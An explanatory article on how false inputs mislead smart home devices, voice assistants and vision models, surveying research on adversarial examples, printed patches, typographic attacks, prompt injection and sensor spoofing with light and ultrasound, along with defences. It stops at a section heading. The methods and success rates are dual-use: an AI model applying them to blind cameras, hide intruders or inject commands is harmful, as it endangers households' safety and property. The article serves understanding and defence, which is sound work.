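# How false inputs make smart home devices and voice assistants malfunction

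## How smart home devices turn signals into actions

A smart home device is a networked household product that senses, acts or does both. Examples include cameras, locks, thermostats, doorbells and lamps. Many respond to a voice assistant, software such as Alexa, Siri or Google's assistants that answers or carries out spoken requests. An actuator is the part of a device that changes something physical, such as the motor in a lock or the relay that switches a boiler.

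Most of these products have no way to check the inputs they act on. A thermostat turns on the heating when a small component reaches a certain electrical resistance. A doorbell announces a visitor when a model gives a pattern of pixels a high enough score for "person". Anyone who can alter the resistance or the pixels, or get words to an assistant, can make the product do something its owner never asked for, even though every part works as the maker intended.

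According to EIA's *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024* (2026), a preliminary table from the US government's energy statistics agency, about 47 million of the country's 132.5 million homes have at least one smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and a built-in voice assistant. In about 12 million homes, roughly one in eleven US homes, the speaker also controls a security system, cameras or locks, so a misheard sentence can affect these devices. The agency's 16,676 respondents answered in late 2024 and early 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *More U.S. Homes Used LEDs Over Other Bulb Types For Indoor Lighting* (2026). In a later survey of 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 35% had a smart speaker in February 2026. For devices with AI features, the shares were 18% for doorbells, 13% for robot vacuums and 11% for thermostats.

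Some of the larger figures for connected devices overstate smart home use because they count other devices too. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that 70% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union used a connected device in 2024, but 58% used a connected television, compared with 14% for home energy management, 13% for appliances and 12% for home security. Euronews (2025), drawing on Eurostat's data, puts use of virtual assistants in smart speakers at 16%. In the UK, about 49% of adults say they own a voice-activated speaker, according to Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026), a share that has levelled off after rising from 38% in 2021/22. Parks Associates' *Consumer tech holds steady as ecosystem value overtakes market disruption* puts the average American household with internet access at 17.8 connected devices, including phones and computers.

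### From a spoken request to a moving bolt

Suppose a resident says the wake word, the phrase that makes a voice assistant start recording and interpreting speech, and then asks it to unlock the front door.

Speech changes the air pressure, which bends the membrane of a microphone inside the smart speaker and produces a small, changing voltage. The design relies on the assumption that only sound changes this voltage and that the sound comes from a person in the room. But a recording of the resident, or another disturbance that bends the membrane or reaches the wiring in the same pattern, produces the same voltage.

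An amplifier and a converter then turn the voltage into a stream of numbers, typically 16,000 a second for speech. That rate can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, half the number of samples per second, so the hardware has to filter out anything higher before the conversion. Any higher frequency that gets through the filter appears in the numbers as a false, lower one. For example, a 15,000-hertz tone appears as a 1,000-hertz tone. All later steps use only these numbers, so they depend on the filter and converter to have kept out everything that was not speech.

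The speaker then interprets the sound it has picked up. A small model on the device computes a score s(x) for each short stretch of audio x, which estimates how likely it is that someone has just spoken the wake word. The speaker starts recording when s(x) ≥ θ, a threshold chosen by the maker. Lowering θ makes television dialogue more likely to set the speaker off, while raising it makes the owner more likely to have to repeat herself. The recording then usually goes to the maker's servers, where a larger model picks the likeliest words and another program turns them into a command with an action (unlock) and a target (front door). Both models are built on the assumption that the audio resembles the audio they were trained on. When it is quite different, a model of this sort still returns its best-scoring answer.

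The steps so far do not identify the speaker. The decision step checks that the account is allowed to control the lock, and makers can add other checks, such as a spoken code or a comparison with a stored voice profile. Without these added checks, anyone whose voice reaches the microphone can give commands with the account holder's permissions.

The command travels to the lock as an encrypted message. Before the motor retracts the bolt, the lock's software uses cryptography to verify that a paired controller sent the message. This final check is usually the most rigorous in the chain, but it cannot show that a resident wanted the door open.

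Other devices have shorter or longer chains. A simple thermostat has no learned model. It turns a temperature-sensitive resistance into a number and compares that number with the setting to decide whether to close a relay. This design assumes that the air around the sensor is as warm as the air in the room. A camera passes pixel values to a model that returns a label and a confidence score, and the owner gets a phone alert if the confidence passes a threshold. Where a household has set up an automation rule, a stored instruction of the form "if this event happens, do that", the output of one chain becomes the input of another. A language-model assistant uses a large language model to make decisions and can call tools, including home controls. The same model works out what the words mean and whether to act on them, which makes it harder to keep information separate from orders.

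### Three kinds of falsehood

People can mislead such a chain in three ways, which differ in where the first wrong value appears.

A false physical signal introduces an error at the start of the process. If somebody holds a hair dryer to a thermostat, the sensor may correctly read 30 degrees even though the house is cooler. Replay and signal injection also fall into this category. Replay presents a recording of a genuine signal as if it were happening now, while signal injection uses sound, light or electromagnetic waves to act on the sensor's physical workings or wiring. Spoofing is the general term for making a device accept a false signal, identity or message as genuine.

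A crafted signal is one that a sensor records accurately but that someone has shaped to make a model produce the wrong output. For example, a camera may record a scene correctly, yet the model labels it wrongly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, meaning one that makes a machine-learning model err although a person sees or hears little difference. More accurate sensors do not prevent the error, because it occurs in the model.

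A device can sense and recognize false words or data without error. For example, a voice assistant may correctly transcribe a command that a visitor calls through the letterbox, but wrongly treat it as an order from the household. Similarly, a device may receive a wrong outdoor temperature from a weather service and have no basis for rejecting it. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in text or audio steer a language model as though its user had given them.

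Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A recording of the owner's voice, for example, is both a false signal and an order from someone without the right to give it. The categories still help in choosing a remedy, because a sensor that can tell a live voice from a loudspeaker will block the recording but not a visitor who speaks a command through the letterbox.

False inputs can make a smart home device malfunction without anyone breaking into it. An intruder who does break in uses a flaw in the code, or a password that nobody changed, to run commands, copy data or alter the program. The maker can fix the flaw with an update. Someone who deceives a device leaves its code untouched and uses an input that the maker provided for everyone, so a fully updated product with sound encryption may be just as exposed, and its log will contain an ordinary request or reading. Deception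 usually achieves less than a break-in, causing one wrong action for as long as the false input lasts. An attacker can also combine the two by taking over a cheap sensor and sending false reports to everything that relies on it.

### Stross's prediction

The novelist Charlie Stross (2021) discussed these themes for a general audience in *Lying to the ghost in the machine*, a March post on his blog, Charlie's Diary. Because neural networks are expensive to train, he wrote, developers adapt ready-made ones, and each product inherits the original network's weaknesses. Cheap connected gadgets similarly inherit an old, unpatched operating system with a fixed administrator password. Stross expected this to be the future of security holes in connected appliances, and wrote of the borrowed networks that "in five years' time they're going to be everywhere".

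CLIP is a neural network that learned from images and their captions on the internet by picking the right caption for a picture out of 32,768. It returned "apple" for a Granny Smith, but "iPod" once someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on the fruit. This was an early case of a typographic attack, in which written words in a scene mislead a vision model, and it required no password.

The essay mixes problems that the distinction above separates. Stross introduces CLIP just after describing networks in which a saboteur has planted a hidden weakness before anyone adopts them, but the iPod error came from ordinary training, not sabotage. CLIP had learned to associate written words with objects. In his most alarming scene, a "griefer", someone who harasses people for fun, uploads a patch to a home security camera so that it identifies the owner as a wanted criminal and the owner's phone as a gun,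 and police arrive. This is a software break-in that targets a model. Vetting a supplier's network would guard against the saboteur and locking down updates would guard against the griefer, but neither precaution would stop the sticker from working.

The forecast has held up reasonably well. Its five years ended in March 2026, a month after Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had AI doorbells at home, which is far from universal but no longer rare. Pew did not ask which models the doorbells run, so the figure is evidence of how widely recognisers have spread in homes, but not of how many makers reuse the same few models.

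### Who would lie to a device

In Stross's essay, thieves and griefers give devices false inputs. In an actual home, more kinds of people can do this, and their position matters more than their skill.

| Who | Aim | Usual position | What that position allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | Open a lock, or keep a camera from raising an alert | Outside the window or door | Light, sound or radio waves directed at a sensor; objects held up to an outdoor camera; a shouted command |
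| Abusive partner | Control, frighten or watch someone | In the room, often with a valid account | Any physical signal; recordings of the other person's voice; ordinary commands |
| Prankster | Amusement | In the room as a guest, or heard there through a video or broadcast | Spoken commands; altered objects |
| Remote criminal | Money, data or entry, across many homes | On the home network, or able only to send a message | False device reports; text or audio that an assistant will process |
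| Resident | Privacy | In the room, as the device's owner | Covering, confusing or feeding any sensor |

Someone in the room is the hardest attacker to guard against, because they can often produce the real event instead of faking it. If they warm the whole hallway, every thermometer there will show the same rise. An abusive partner may not need to deceive any device. The lock's software accepts a command from a valid account as genuine, on the false assumption that one member of a household acts for all of them. A burglar outside can only affect sensors within reach of a beam, a sound or a line of sight, and could more easily break in with a crowbar.

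An attacker who shines light through a window can target only one house at a time, but a remote criminal can send a message to thousands of people for almost nothing. The message does harm only if a program treats its contents as more than text to display, as a language-model assistant does when it reads its owner's mail or calendar.

### Residents who deceive their own devices

Some research focuses on the resident in the last row of the table. In *Countermeasures*, a design project at the Royal College of Art in London, Main (2019) argued that people should learn to lie to the objects around them. While a keyboard records what someone deliberately types, a sensor observes continuously and out of sight, so its owner cannot easily tell what it collects. Web users can open a private window or block advertisements, but Main found no equivalent for physical objects and set out to provide one,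 with a guide to spotting sensors in kitchens, living rooms and high streets and a bag of cheap tools.

Main used the courtroom oath to sort false inputs into omission, obfuscation and falsification. Omission withholds part of the signal, for instance by putting tape over a lens. It is easy, and the person can see that it works, but a maker can program a device to notice a missing signal. Obfuscation hides the real signal in noise, for instance by vibrating a phone so that its motion sensor cannot register finer movements. Falsification supplies a chosen false signal. A magnet near an iPhone locked its compass on a wrong heading, and a cardboard jig rocked a phone to imitate walking. Main also sealed an iPhone 8 in a plastic bag with some air and pressed gently, which sharply changed the phone's altitude reading.

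Omission, such as covering a sensor, doesn't fit neatly with the other two kinds of false input because it adds nothing untrue. It becomes a false input only if the device's software treats a missing signal as information, as when a heating system treats the house as empty because a sensor detects no motion in the hallway.

Most of the tools in the bag show that sensors are easy to mislead, but they work on phones, which Main chose as the most common and richest source of sensors, so they don't show much about household appliances. Ars Electronica's *Project Alias* describes a 3D-printed attachment for always-listening household devices, designed by Bjørn Karmann and Tore Knudsen. It gives people control over these devices when they are not using them.

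It is less certain whether many residents want such things. In SOCIAM's *Pro-Social Deception*, Oxford researchers showed people sketches of fictional tools, with names like "liePhone", that would deceive on their behalf, and reported that many were open to them. But people who like a sketch may not want to use the real tool. In *Evading Big Brother*, Main and Yamada-Rice asked 12 children aged 8 to 12 what they knew about the sensors in phones, watches, speakers and consoles, and whether they would like to block or subvert them. A group that small can suggest how children think about sensors, but not how common any view is.

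Main argues that a sensor which observes people without their knowledge has already started the deception, so it is doubtful that the sensor has any right to the truth. *Lying to the ghost in the machine* (2021), downes.ca's short commentary on Stross's essay, suggests more hesitantly that the ethics of lying to an AI would depend on what the AI is for, which people seldom know. Shared homes raise a more practical problem, because tape over the hallway motion sensor keeps one resident's movements from the manufacturer but also disables the burglar alarm that another resident depends on. If manufacturers design their products to reject false readings, the products will also reject the ones that owners create to protect their privacy.

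## How altered objects and images fool vision models

The vision model in a home camera learns from a large set of labelled pictures, and its maker tests how often it correctly labels other pictures of the same kind. A good result means that the model seldom fails on pictures that turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for pictures on which it does fail, called adversarial examples.

### Many small changes in one direction

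An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. An attacker looks for the smallest change to a picture that raises a wrong label's score above the right one's. Researchers often instead set a limit, ε, on how much any pixel's value may change, and look for the change within that limit that most increases the classifier's error.

The simplest case is a linear model with a single score, positive for "person" and negative for "no person". It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

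s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. To hide a person, the attacker does the opposite.

Suppose a model scores a picture for "person" by multiplying the brightness of each of its 10,000 pixels, from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Changing one pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, moves the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. If the signs of the changes are chosen so that all 10,000 move the score the same way, it moves by 2.0. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much. If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a drop from +1 to −1 cuts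 the probability of "person" from 73% to 27%.

The advantage of a chosen change over a random one is √n, where n is the number of pixels. Sensor noise resembles the random change, so a camera can cope with a grainy night picture but still fail on a clean one that somebody has altered.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put forward this explanation and applied it to neural networks, which are not linear as a whole. Their gradient-sign step is

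η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the picture, and J is the loss, which training tries to reduce. The loss is high when a network with parameters θ gives a poor answer for picture x, whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number for each pixel, and the sign of that number shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives all the signs at once.

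With ε = 0.25 on pictures of handwritten digits, which people could still read easily, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changing a photograph by about the smallest brightness step in an image file was enough to alter another network's answer. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports an error rate of 63% to 69% for the same method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Newer models are also vulnerable. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks that replace what a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, finds in an image. These attacks change no pixel by more than 4/255, which is less than in the worked example.

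The linear explanation assumes that a network behaves almost linearly around any given picture, and the arithmetic above is exact only for linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that a picture and its gradient-sign version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. This counts against the explanation, although the gradient-sign step still fools these networks.

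### Attacking a model from outside

The gradient-sign step is a white-box attack because it needs the network's parameters. A black-box attack works without them. Somebody who wants to fool a neighbour's doorbell usually has no access to its model, so the practical danger depends largely on transfer, the tendency of an example built against one model to fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. They attributed this to the networks' similar, nearly linear behaviour. An attacker can therefore build an example against their own model and present it to the target.

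If a device maker has adapted a ready-made network, as Stross expected, an attacker may be able to download the same network and start with a white-box attack on a model similar to the real target. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) covers a much more restricted attacker, who sees only the model's final answer and no scores.

### Printed patches

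Unless a burglar tampers with the camera hardware, they can only change what is in front of the lens, not edit the recorded pixels. A printed pattern looks different from each angle and distance, lighting shifts its colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every shade. Changes of 0.02 per pixel are therefore unlikely to survive being printed and filmed.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their attacker may alter a small area of the picture as much as they like. The design problem is to find the patch p that maximises

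E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and A pastes the patch into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over many random pictures, locations and transformations. Because the patch has to work on average, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. Averaging over transformations in this way is called expectation over transformation, and most later physical attacks use it.

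In the best-known test from "Adversarial Patch", a network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed sticker, or patch, on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They trained some patches against five networks together, and others against four networks before testing them on a fifth. Both kinds were better than a picture of a real toaster at getting networks to output "toaster". The patch had a weaker effect on Demitasse, a commercial image-recognition app, and only when it filled a large part of the picture.

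Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because a classifier must choose one label for the whole picture, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected it to have much less effect on a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds, because the detector would report a toaster without changing its other boxes. A camera that announces people needs a detector to find them anywhere in the frame, so hiding a person from it requires a different patch.

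Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made one. Their target, the detector YOLOv2, proposes many candidate boxes and gives each an "objectness" score, the probability that it contains any object at all. They kept the detector fixed and adjusted the pixels of the patch to reduce

L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, L_tv penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and α and β weight these two terms. During training, the researchers rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast.

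Researchers tested a patch trained to hide people from the detector YOLOv2, counting the people it found in unaltered street photographs as 100%. The detector still found 87.14% with a square of random noise over each person, but 26.46% with the trained patch, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. A patch that lowered only the "person" score was much weaker, leaving 77.58%. These figures come from patches pasted into photographs by computer. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed version about 40 cm square. They judged that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

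Others have since tested printed patterns on moving people. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports a success rate of 47% outdoors, against 17% for an earlier patch printed on the same style of shirt. In 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, the patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best head-on from 1 to 1.5 metres away, and less well from 30 degrees to either side. A person ringing a doorbell stands at about that distance, but one crossing a driveway usually does not. Clothing with an all-over pattern works better from different angles. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success above 90% at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

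Face recognition has a similar weakness. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), five volunteers used patterns on a smartphone screen to stop a commercial face-recognition camera from recognising them. A server took between ten minutes and an hour to produce each person's set of patterns. A blank screen or a random pattern did not work. The attack would matter to a household that relies on such a camera to tell residents from strangers, though making the camera accept a stranger as a resident would be harder.

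Whether a pattern fools a model also depends on the model's age. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested 11 current models small enough to run on a device, including detectors and vision-language models. T-shirt patterns other researchers had designed against older detectors had no effect on any of them. Liang, Luo and Yuan then trained a new patch for each model, with full access to its parameters. To separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the body, they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square the same size as the patch. The table shows the results for seven of the 11 models.

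| Model | Type | Patch succeeded (% of pictures) | Model returned no box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector, fixed categories | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Detector, fixed categories | 61.9 | 53.5 |
| YOLO-World | Detector, categories given as text | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language model | 57.7 | 56.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language model | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 20.1 | 0.0 |
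| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language model | 9.2 | 0.7 |

Replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not reliably protect a camera. The format of the model's output matters more. A detector reports a box only if its score passes a threshold, and InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 write a special marker before the coordinates. A patch that suppresses the score or the marker removes the box. Qwen3-VL and MiniCPM-V write coordinates as ordinary text, so they nearly always return a box, and the patch can only move it to the wrong place.

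Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a system that relies on the model can notice when it returns nothing. That is true of a robot following a person, but for a security camera a missing box is worse. It looks the same as an empty porch, so the owner gets no alert, while a misplaced box may still trigger one. Models that always return a box aren't automatically safe either. The study tested whether they could locate the person, but not whether they could tell if anyone was there, which a camera must do first.

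The success rates also depend on the images and the wording of the request. On street photographs taken from a vehicle, which the patches had not been trained on, success against PaliGemma 2 fell from 55.2% to 15.4%, while success against YOLO11s rose from 78.3% to 86.1%. Rewording the request to MiniCPM-V raised the rate from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%. Liang and colleagues added every patch digitally, so their figures measure how vulnerable the models are to an attacker who knows them fully, but give little indication of how often a printed shirt would work outside a house.

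### Written words as evidence

Designing a patch takes computation, but a handwritten label was enough to make OpenAI's CLIP model mistake an apple for an iPod. OpenAI described this weakness in 2021, naming the method a typographic attack and writing that it "requires no more technology than pen and paper". According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in its wrong answer with the label than in its right answer without it.

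This error comes from the way CLIP was trained. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training on 400 million pictures and captions from the web made the two lists more similar when a picture and caption belonged together, and less similar when they did not. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod" and picks the closest. On the web, the words in a picture often match its caption, as on a shop sign, a book cover or a product box. Lettering is therefore a good clue to the right caption, so training strengthens any part of the network that responds to it. The training does not teach CLIP to tell whether a word on an object names that object or was stuck there by somebody.

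In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found units in the vision model CLIP that respond to the same idea in different forms. One responds to spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and CLIP classified a poodle as a piggy bank when the researchers wrote dollar signs over its picture. When they placed the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

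Pixel changes and written words exploit different weaknesses, and an attacker can combine them. In *Pixels still beat text*, a sticker with the word "BIRD" made CLIP classify a dog as a bird, and a small change to the pixels then changed the classification to "frog". Putting the same label on a picture of a bird made it easier to classify but no harder to attack by changing pixels.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of real written labels. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it. The researchers also made a version of each picture with the word painted out, to measure the effect of the word alone. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models of the same general type as CLIP, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes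 caused larger drops.

Models that answer in sentences varied much more. LLaVA-Llama3, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 98.1% to 39.5%, so it chose the word more often than the object. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell 8.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o fell 2.7, though both are now several generations old. Within a family, versions with a larger language model were usually harder to fool. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lost 15.8 points, and the 12-billion version lost 47.1. Size isn't the only factor, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model lost 27.9 points. Still, a camera that runs a small model on its own chip is probably easier to fool with a note than one that sends its pictures to a large model on the maker's servers.

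When a home device acts on a vision model's label, a labeling error can lead to a wrong physical action. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing the name of the requested object in simulated homes, where a robot had to find the object and carry it somewhere else. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 attempts, taking the sticker itself in 37 and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. The robot stored each label in its map of the room, so in several runs it came back for a sticker it had seen earlier that was no longer in view.

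A stricter threshold would not have helped. The correct objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 for similarity to the request, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The stickers scored in the same range as the correct objects, so any threshold high enough to reject the stickers would also have rejected the correct objects. A major limitation of the experiment is that the robot's standard detector does not respond to written text, and Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to it to imitate the design of other robots. The robot also performed poorly, and the 59 attempts were the only ones out of 1,199 in which it got far enough without an attack for a fair comparison.

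Some home cameras now use a type of model that written words can mislead. Google's *Gemini for Home* replaces alerts such as "person detected" with descriptions, and Google gives the example of a USPS delivery driver placing a package on the porch. The model probably needs to read a logo or a uniform to identify a USPS driver, which gives an intruder a reason to wear one. None of the experiments described here used Google's Nest cameras, so it is unclear how far a patch or a label would mislead them. Gemini also makes mistakes without any attacker. 9to5Google reports that it described a leaf blower as a rake, and that The Verge found it had called a homeowner's shotgun a garden tool. An owner used to such errors would have little reason to suspect that an attacker had caused one.

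Text in a picture can also work as an instruction, as *QuISE* (2026) points out, which makes it a form of prompt injection.

### Defences inside the model

**Adversarial training** adds attacked pictures to the training set with their correct labels, and makes new ones as the model changes. In the linear example, the worst possible change moves the score by 2.0, so training in effect requires the model to be right on every picture even after 2.0 is subtracted from its margin. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits this way, its error rate on gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86.2% or higher, as the hundredfold gap in the example would suggest. When the improved network was wrong, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

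Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on digits, where a larger network trained this way made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures than before. It usually reduces accuracy on colour photographs, because the network has to ignore faint clues that an attacker could forge, and some of them are useful. It also needs a larger network and more computation, and a cheap camera has little capacity for either. A model trained to resist small changes across the whole picture has no particular protection against a patch. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) applies the method to patches, including a search for the most damaging place to put them.

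**Certified robustness** means proving, rather than testing, that small changes to a picture can't alter a model's answer. In the linear example, no change of 0.02 per pixel can move the score by more than 2.0. If a picture scores 2.5, no such change can alter the answer "person", including changes nobody has thought of yet. A picture that scores 1.5 gets no guarantee, even if the answer is right. For deep networks an exact calculation usually takes too long, so researchers use cautious bounds, which leave more pictures without a guarantee.

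*PatchCleanser* (2021) defends against patches by covering part of the picture with a mask and moving the mask around, so that in at least one position it hides the whole patch. If the model gives the right answer under every pair of mask positions, it will also give the right answer after an attacker adds any patch that the mask can cover. The model has to run many times for each picture, and masking an ordinary picture sometimes hides what the model needs to give the right answer. The guarantee is also hard to extend to a patterned jacket, because a mask large enough to hide the jacket would hide most of the person as well.

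**Input cleaning** tries to find and remove the suspicious part of an image before the model processes it. *CertVLA* (2026), which extends certified defences to models that control robots, cites two examples. PatchZero detects a patch and blanks it out, and Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how irregular the pixels are. *PatchBlock* (2026) aims to make this kind of defence light enough for small devices. These methods assume that a patch has a recognisable look, but patches vary. In Liang and colleagues' tests, patches trained against detectors had fine, busy patterns, while those trained against vision-language models had features resembling text.

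Errors caused by written labels can be repaired more directly. *Dyslexify* identifies the parts of CLIP that pass on information about lettering and switches them off without retraining the model. This improves results on pictures with misleading words by up to 22.06%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports a similar repair, also without retraining, that makes object classification substantially more robust to misleading words. Applying it to the image-processing part of several vision-language models also made their answers to questions about such pictures more accurate. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, such repairs reduce the errors but do not eliminate them. A doorbell that ignores lettering might also be unable to tell a courier's van from any other van.

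Many defences worked well until somebody designed an attack against them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and broke two other defences, defensive distillation and MagNet. Such defences usually fail because their inventors tested them against attacks made for the undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the search. If a filter flags irregular patches, the attacker can add a term to the loss function that penalises whatever the filter flags, much as Thys and colleagues added terms for printable colours and smooth transitions. If a cleaning step blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every change within its limits. A maker who relies on anything weaker should assume an informed attacker, since anyone can buy the same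 camera and test patterns in front of it.

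## How light, sound and radio waves feed false readings to cameras and sensors

Adversarial training, masking and input cleaning are all designed for pictures that the camera recorded correctly. Signal injection corrupts the recording itself, so even a perfect model gives the wrong answer because the sensor data doesn't match the real scene.

Light, sound and radio waves can cause false readings because sensors measure things indirectly. A thermometer chip outputs a voltage that normally follows the temperature, and a motion chip outputs how far a microscopic weight has moved. Anything else that changes the voltage or moves the weight produces a false reading in the same form as a true one. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because a secure processor signs whatever reading it receives.

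*On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, a 2020 survey by Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. At the reception stage, the attacker uses the sensor's intended channel, for example by warming the air around a thermometer or pointing a laser at a lens. The perception stage covers adversarial examples and unintended channels, such as sound acting on a motion chip. In the final stage, the attacker takes over the sensor or tampers with the messages it sends. The survey also separates spoofing from jamming, which stops the sensor from working and may be enough for a burglar.

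The difference between intended and unintended channels matters to designers because they can block only the unintended ones without impairing the sensor. A shield or filter can keep radio waves out of a thermometer without making it less accurate, but the thermometer has to be exposed to heat to work.

### Dazzling and flickering light

The simplest way to blind a camera is to shine a bright light into it. Automatic exposure sets the brightness of the whole frame, so a strong enough beam makes the camera darken everything else. Infrared light also works because silicon image sensors detect wavelengths just beyond what people can see. Panoff and colleagues describe how Petit's team, which studied the sensors of self-driving cars, used infrared beams to blind a camera through its automatic exposure. Home cameras usually filter out infrared by day, but many remove the filter at night and light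 the scene with their own infrared lamps, so they are probably easier to dazzle after dark. The attacker needs only a lamp and a clear line of sight. Because the experiment used a vehicle camera, it gives little indication of the distance at which a doorbell camera would fail.

A light that flickers too fast for people to notice can put stripes in a camera's picture. Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture row by row instead of all at once. If a camera takes 1/30 of a second to read 1,080 rows, each row takes about 31 millionths of a second. A lamp that flickers 1,000 times a second then completes one cycle about every 32 rows, so the picture shows about 16 bright rows, then 16 dark ones, and so on. The stripes fade unless the exposure is much shorter than one flicker, because a longer exposure averages light and dark in every row.

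*Invisible Perturbations* (2021) describes how to choose a lamp's flicker so that the coloured stripes it produces mislead a vision model. As with printed patches, the main difficulty was making the pattern work as conditions changed. The lamp has to light the object in the camera's view, and the lamp at a front door usually belongs to the owner. The paper demonstrated the method on camera-based vision in general and doesn't establish a success rate for home cameras.

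### Sound that blurs a still picture

Some cameras use a gyroscope and an accelerometer to measure shaking, and a stabiliser shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture the opposite way to correct for it. The gyroscope and accelerometer each contain a tiny weight on springs, and sound at the weight's natural frequency makes it vibrate. The stabiliser then corrects for camera movement that never happened, which blurs the picture.

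Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, modelled how large the smear would be. If the gyroscope falsely reports a rotation about the lens axis, a point in the picture moves by

ω · T · r

where ω is the false turning speed in radians per second, T is the exposure time and r is the point's distance from the centre in pixels. At 0.5 radians per second, the level that the researchers used in one of their tests, and an exposure of 1/30 of a second, a point 600 pixels from the centre smears across 10 pixels. In bright sun, with an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, the smear is 0.3 pixels, too small to matter. Dim light should therefore help the attacker.

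The researchers then searched for the blur that would make the detector miss an object, report one that wasn't there or mistake one for another. They used only the detector's labels and confidence scores. In simulations on pictures from two collections of road scenes, they could hide every object they tried.

For the physical test, the researchers mounted a Samsung S20 phone in a moving car, about 10 cm from an ultrasonic loudspeaker driven at 8 to 10 watts. They recorded 12 five-second videos, one for each combination of three goals and four scenes. On average, hiding an object succeeded in 98.3% of frames, creating one in 43.7% and altering one in 43.1%. Hiding is easier because almost any heavy blur can hide a car, while making empty road resemble a bus takes a particular blur. Success also varied widely by object and scene. For example, creating a truck on a city lane worked in 17.1%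 of frames, and creating a bus at a crossroads worked in 75.7%.

At 10 watts, the sound could still disturb the phone's gyroscope from 1.1 metres away. That test measured only the gyroscope's output, not whether a detector made mistakes. The team tested no home cameras, and this attack wouldn't work on a wall-mounted camera without a motion-sensing stabiliser.

### Interference with the picture data

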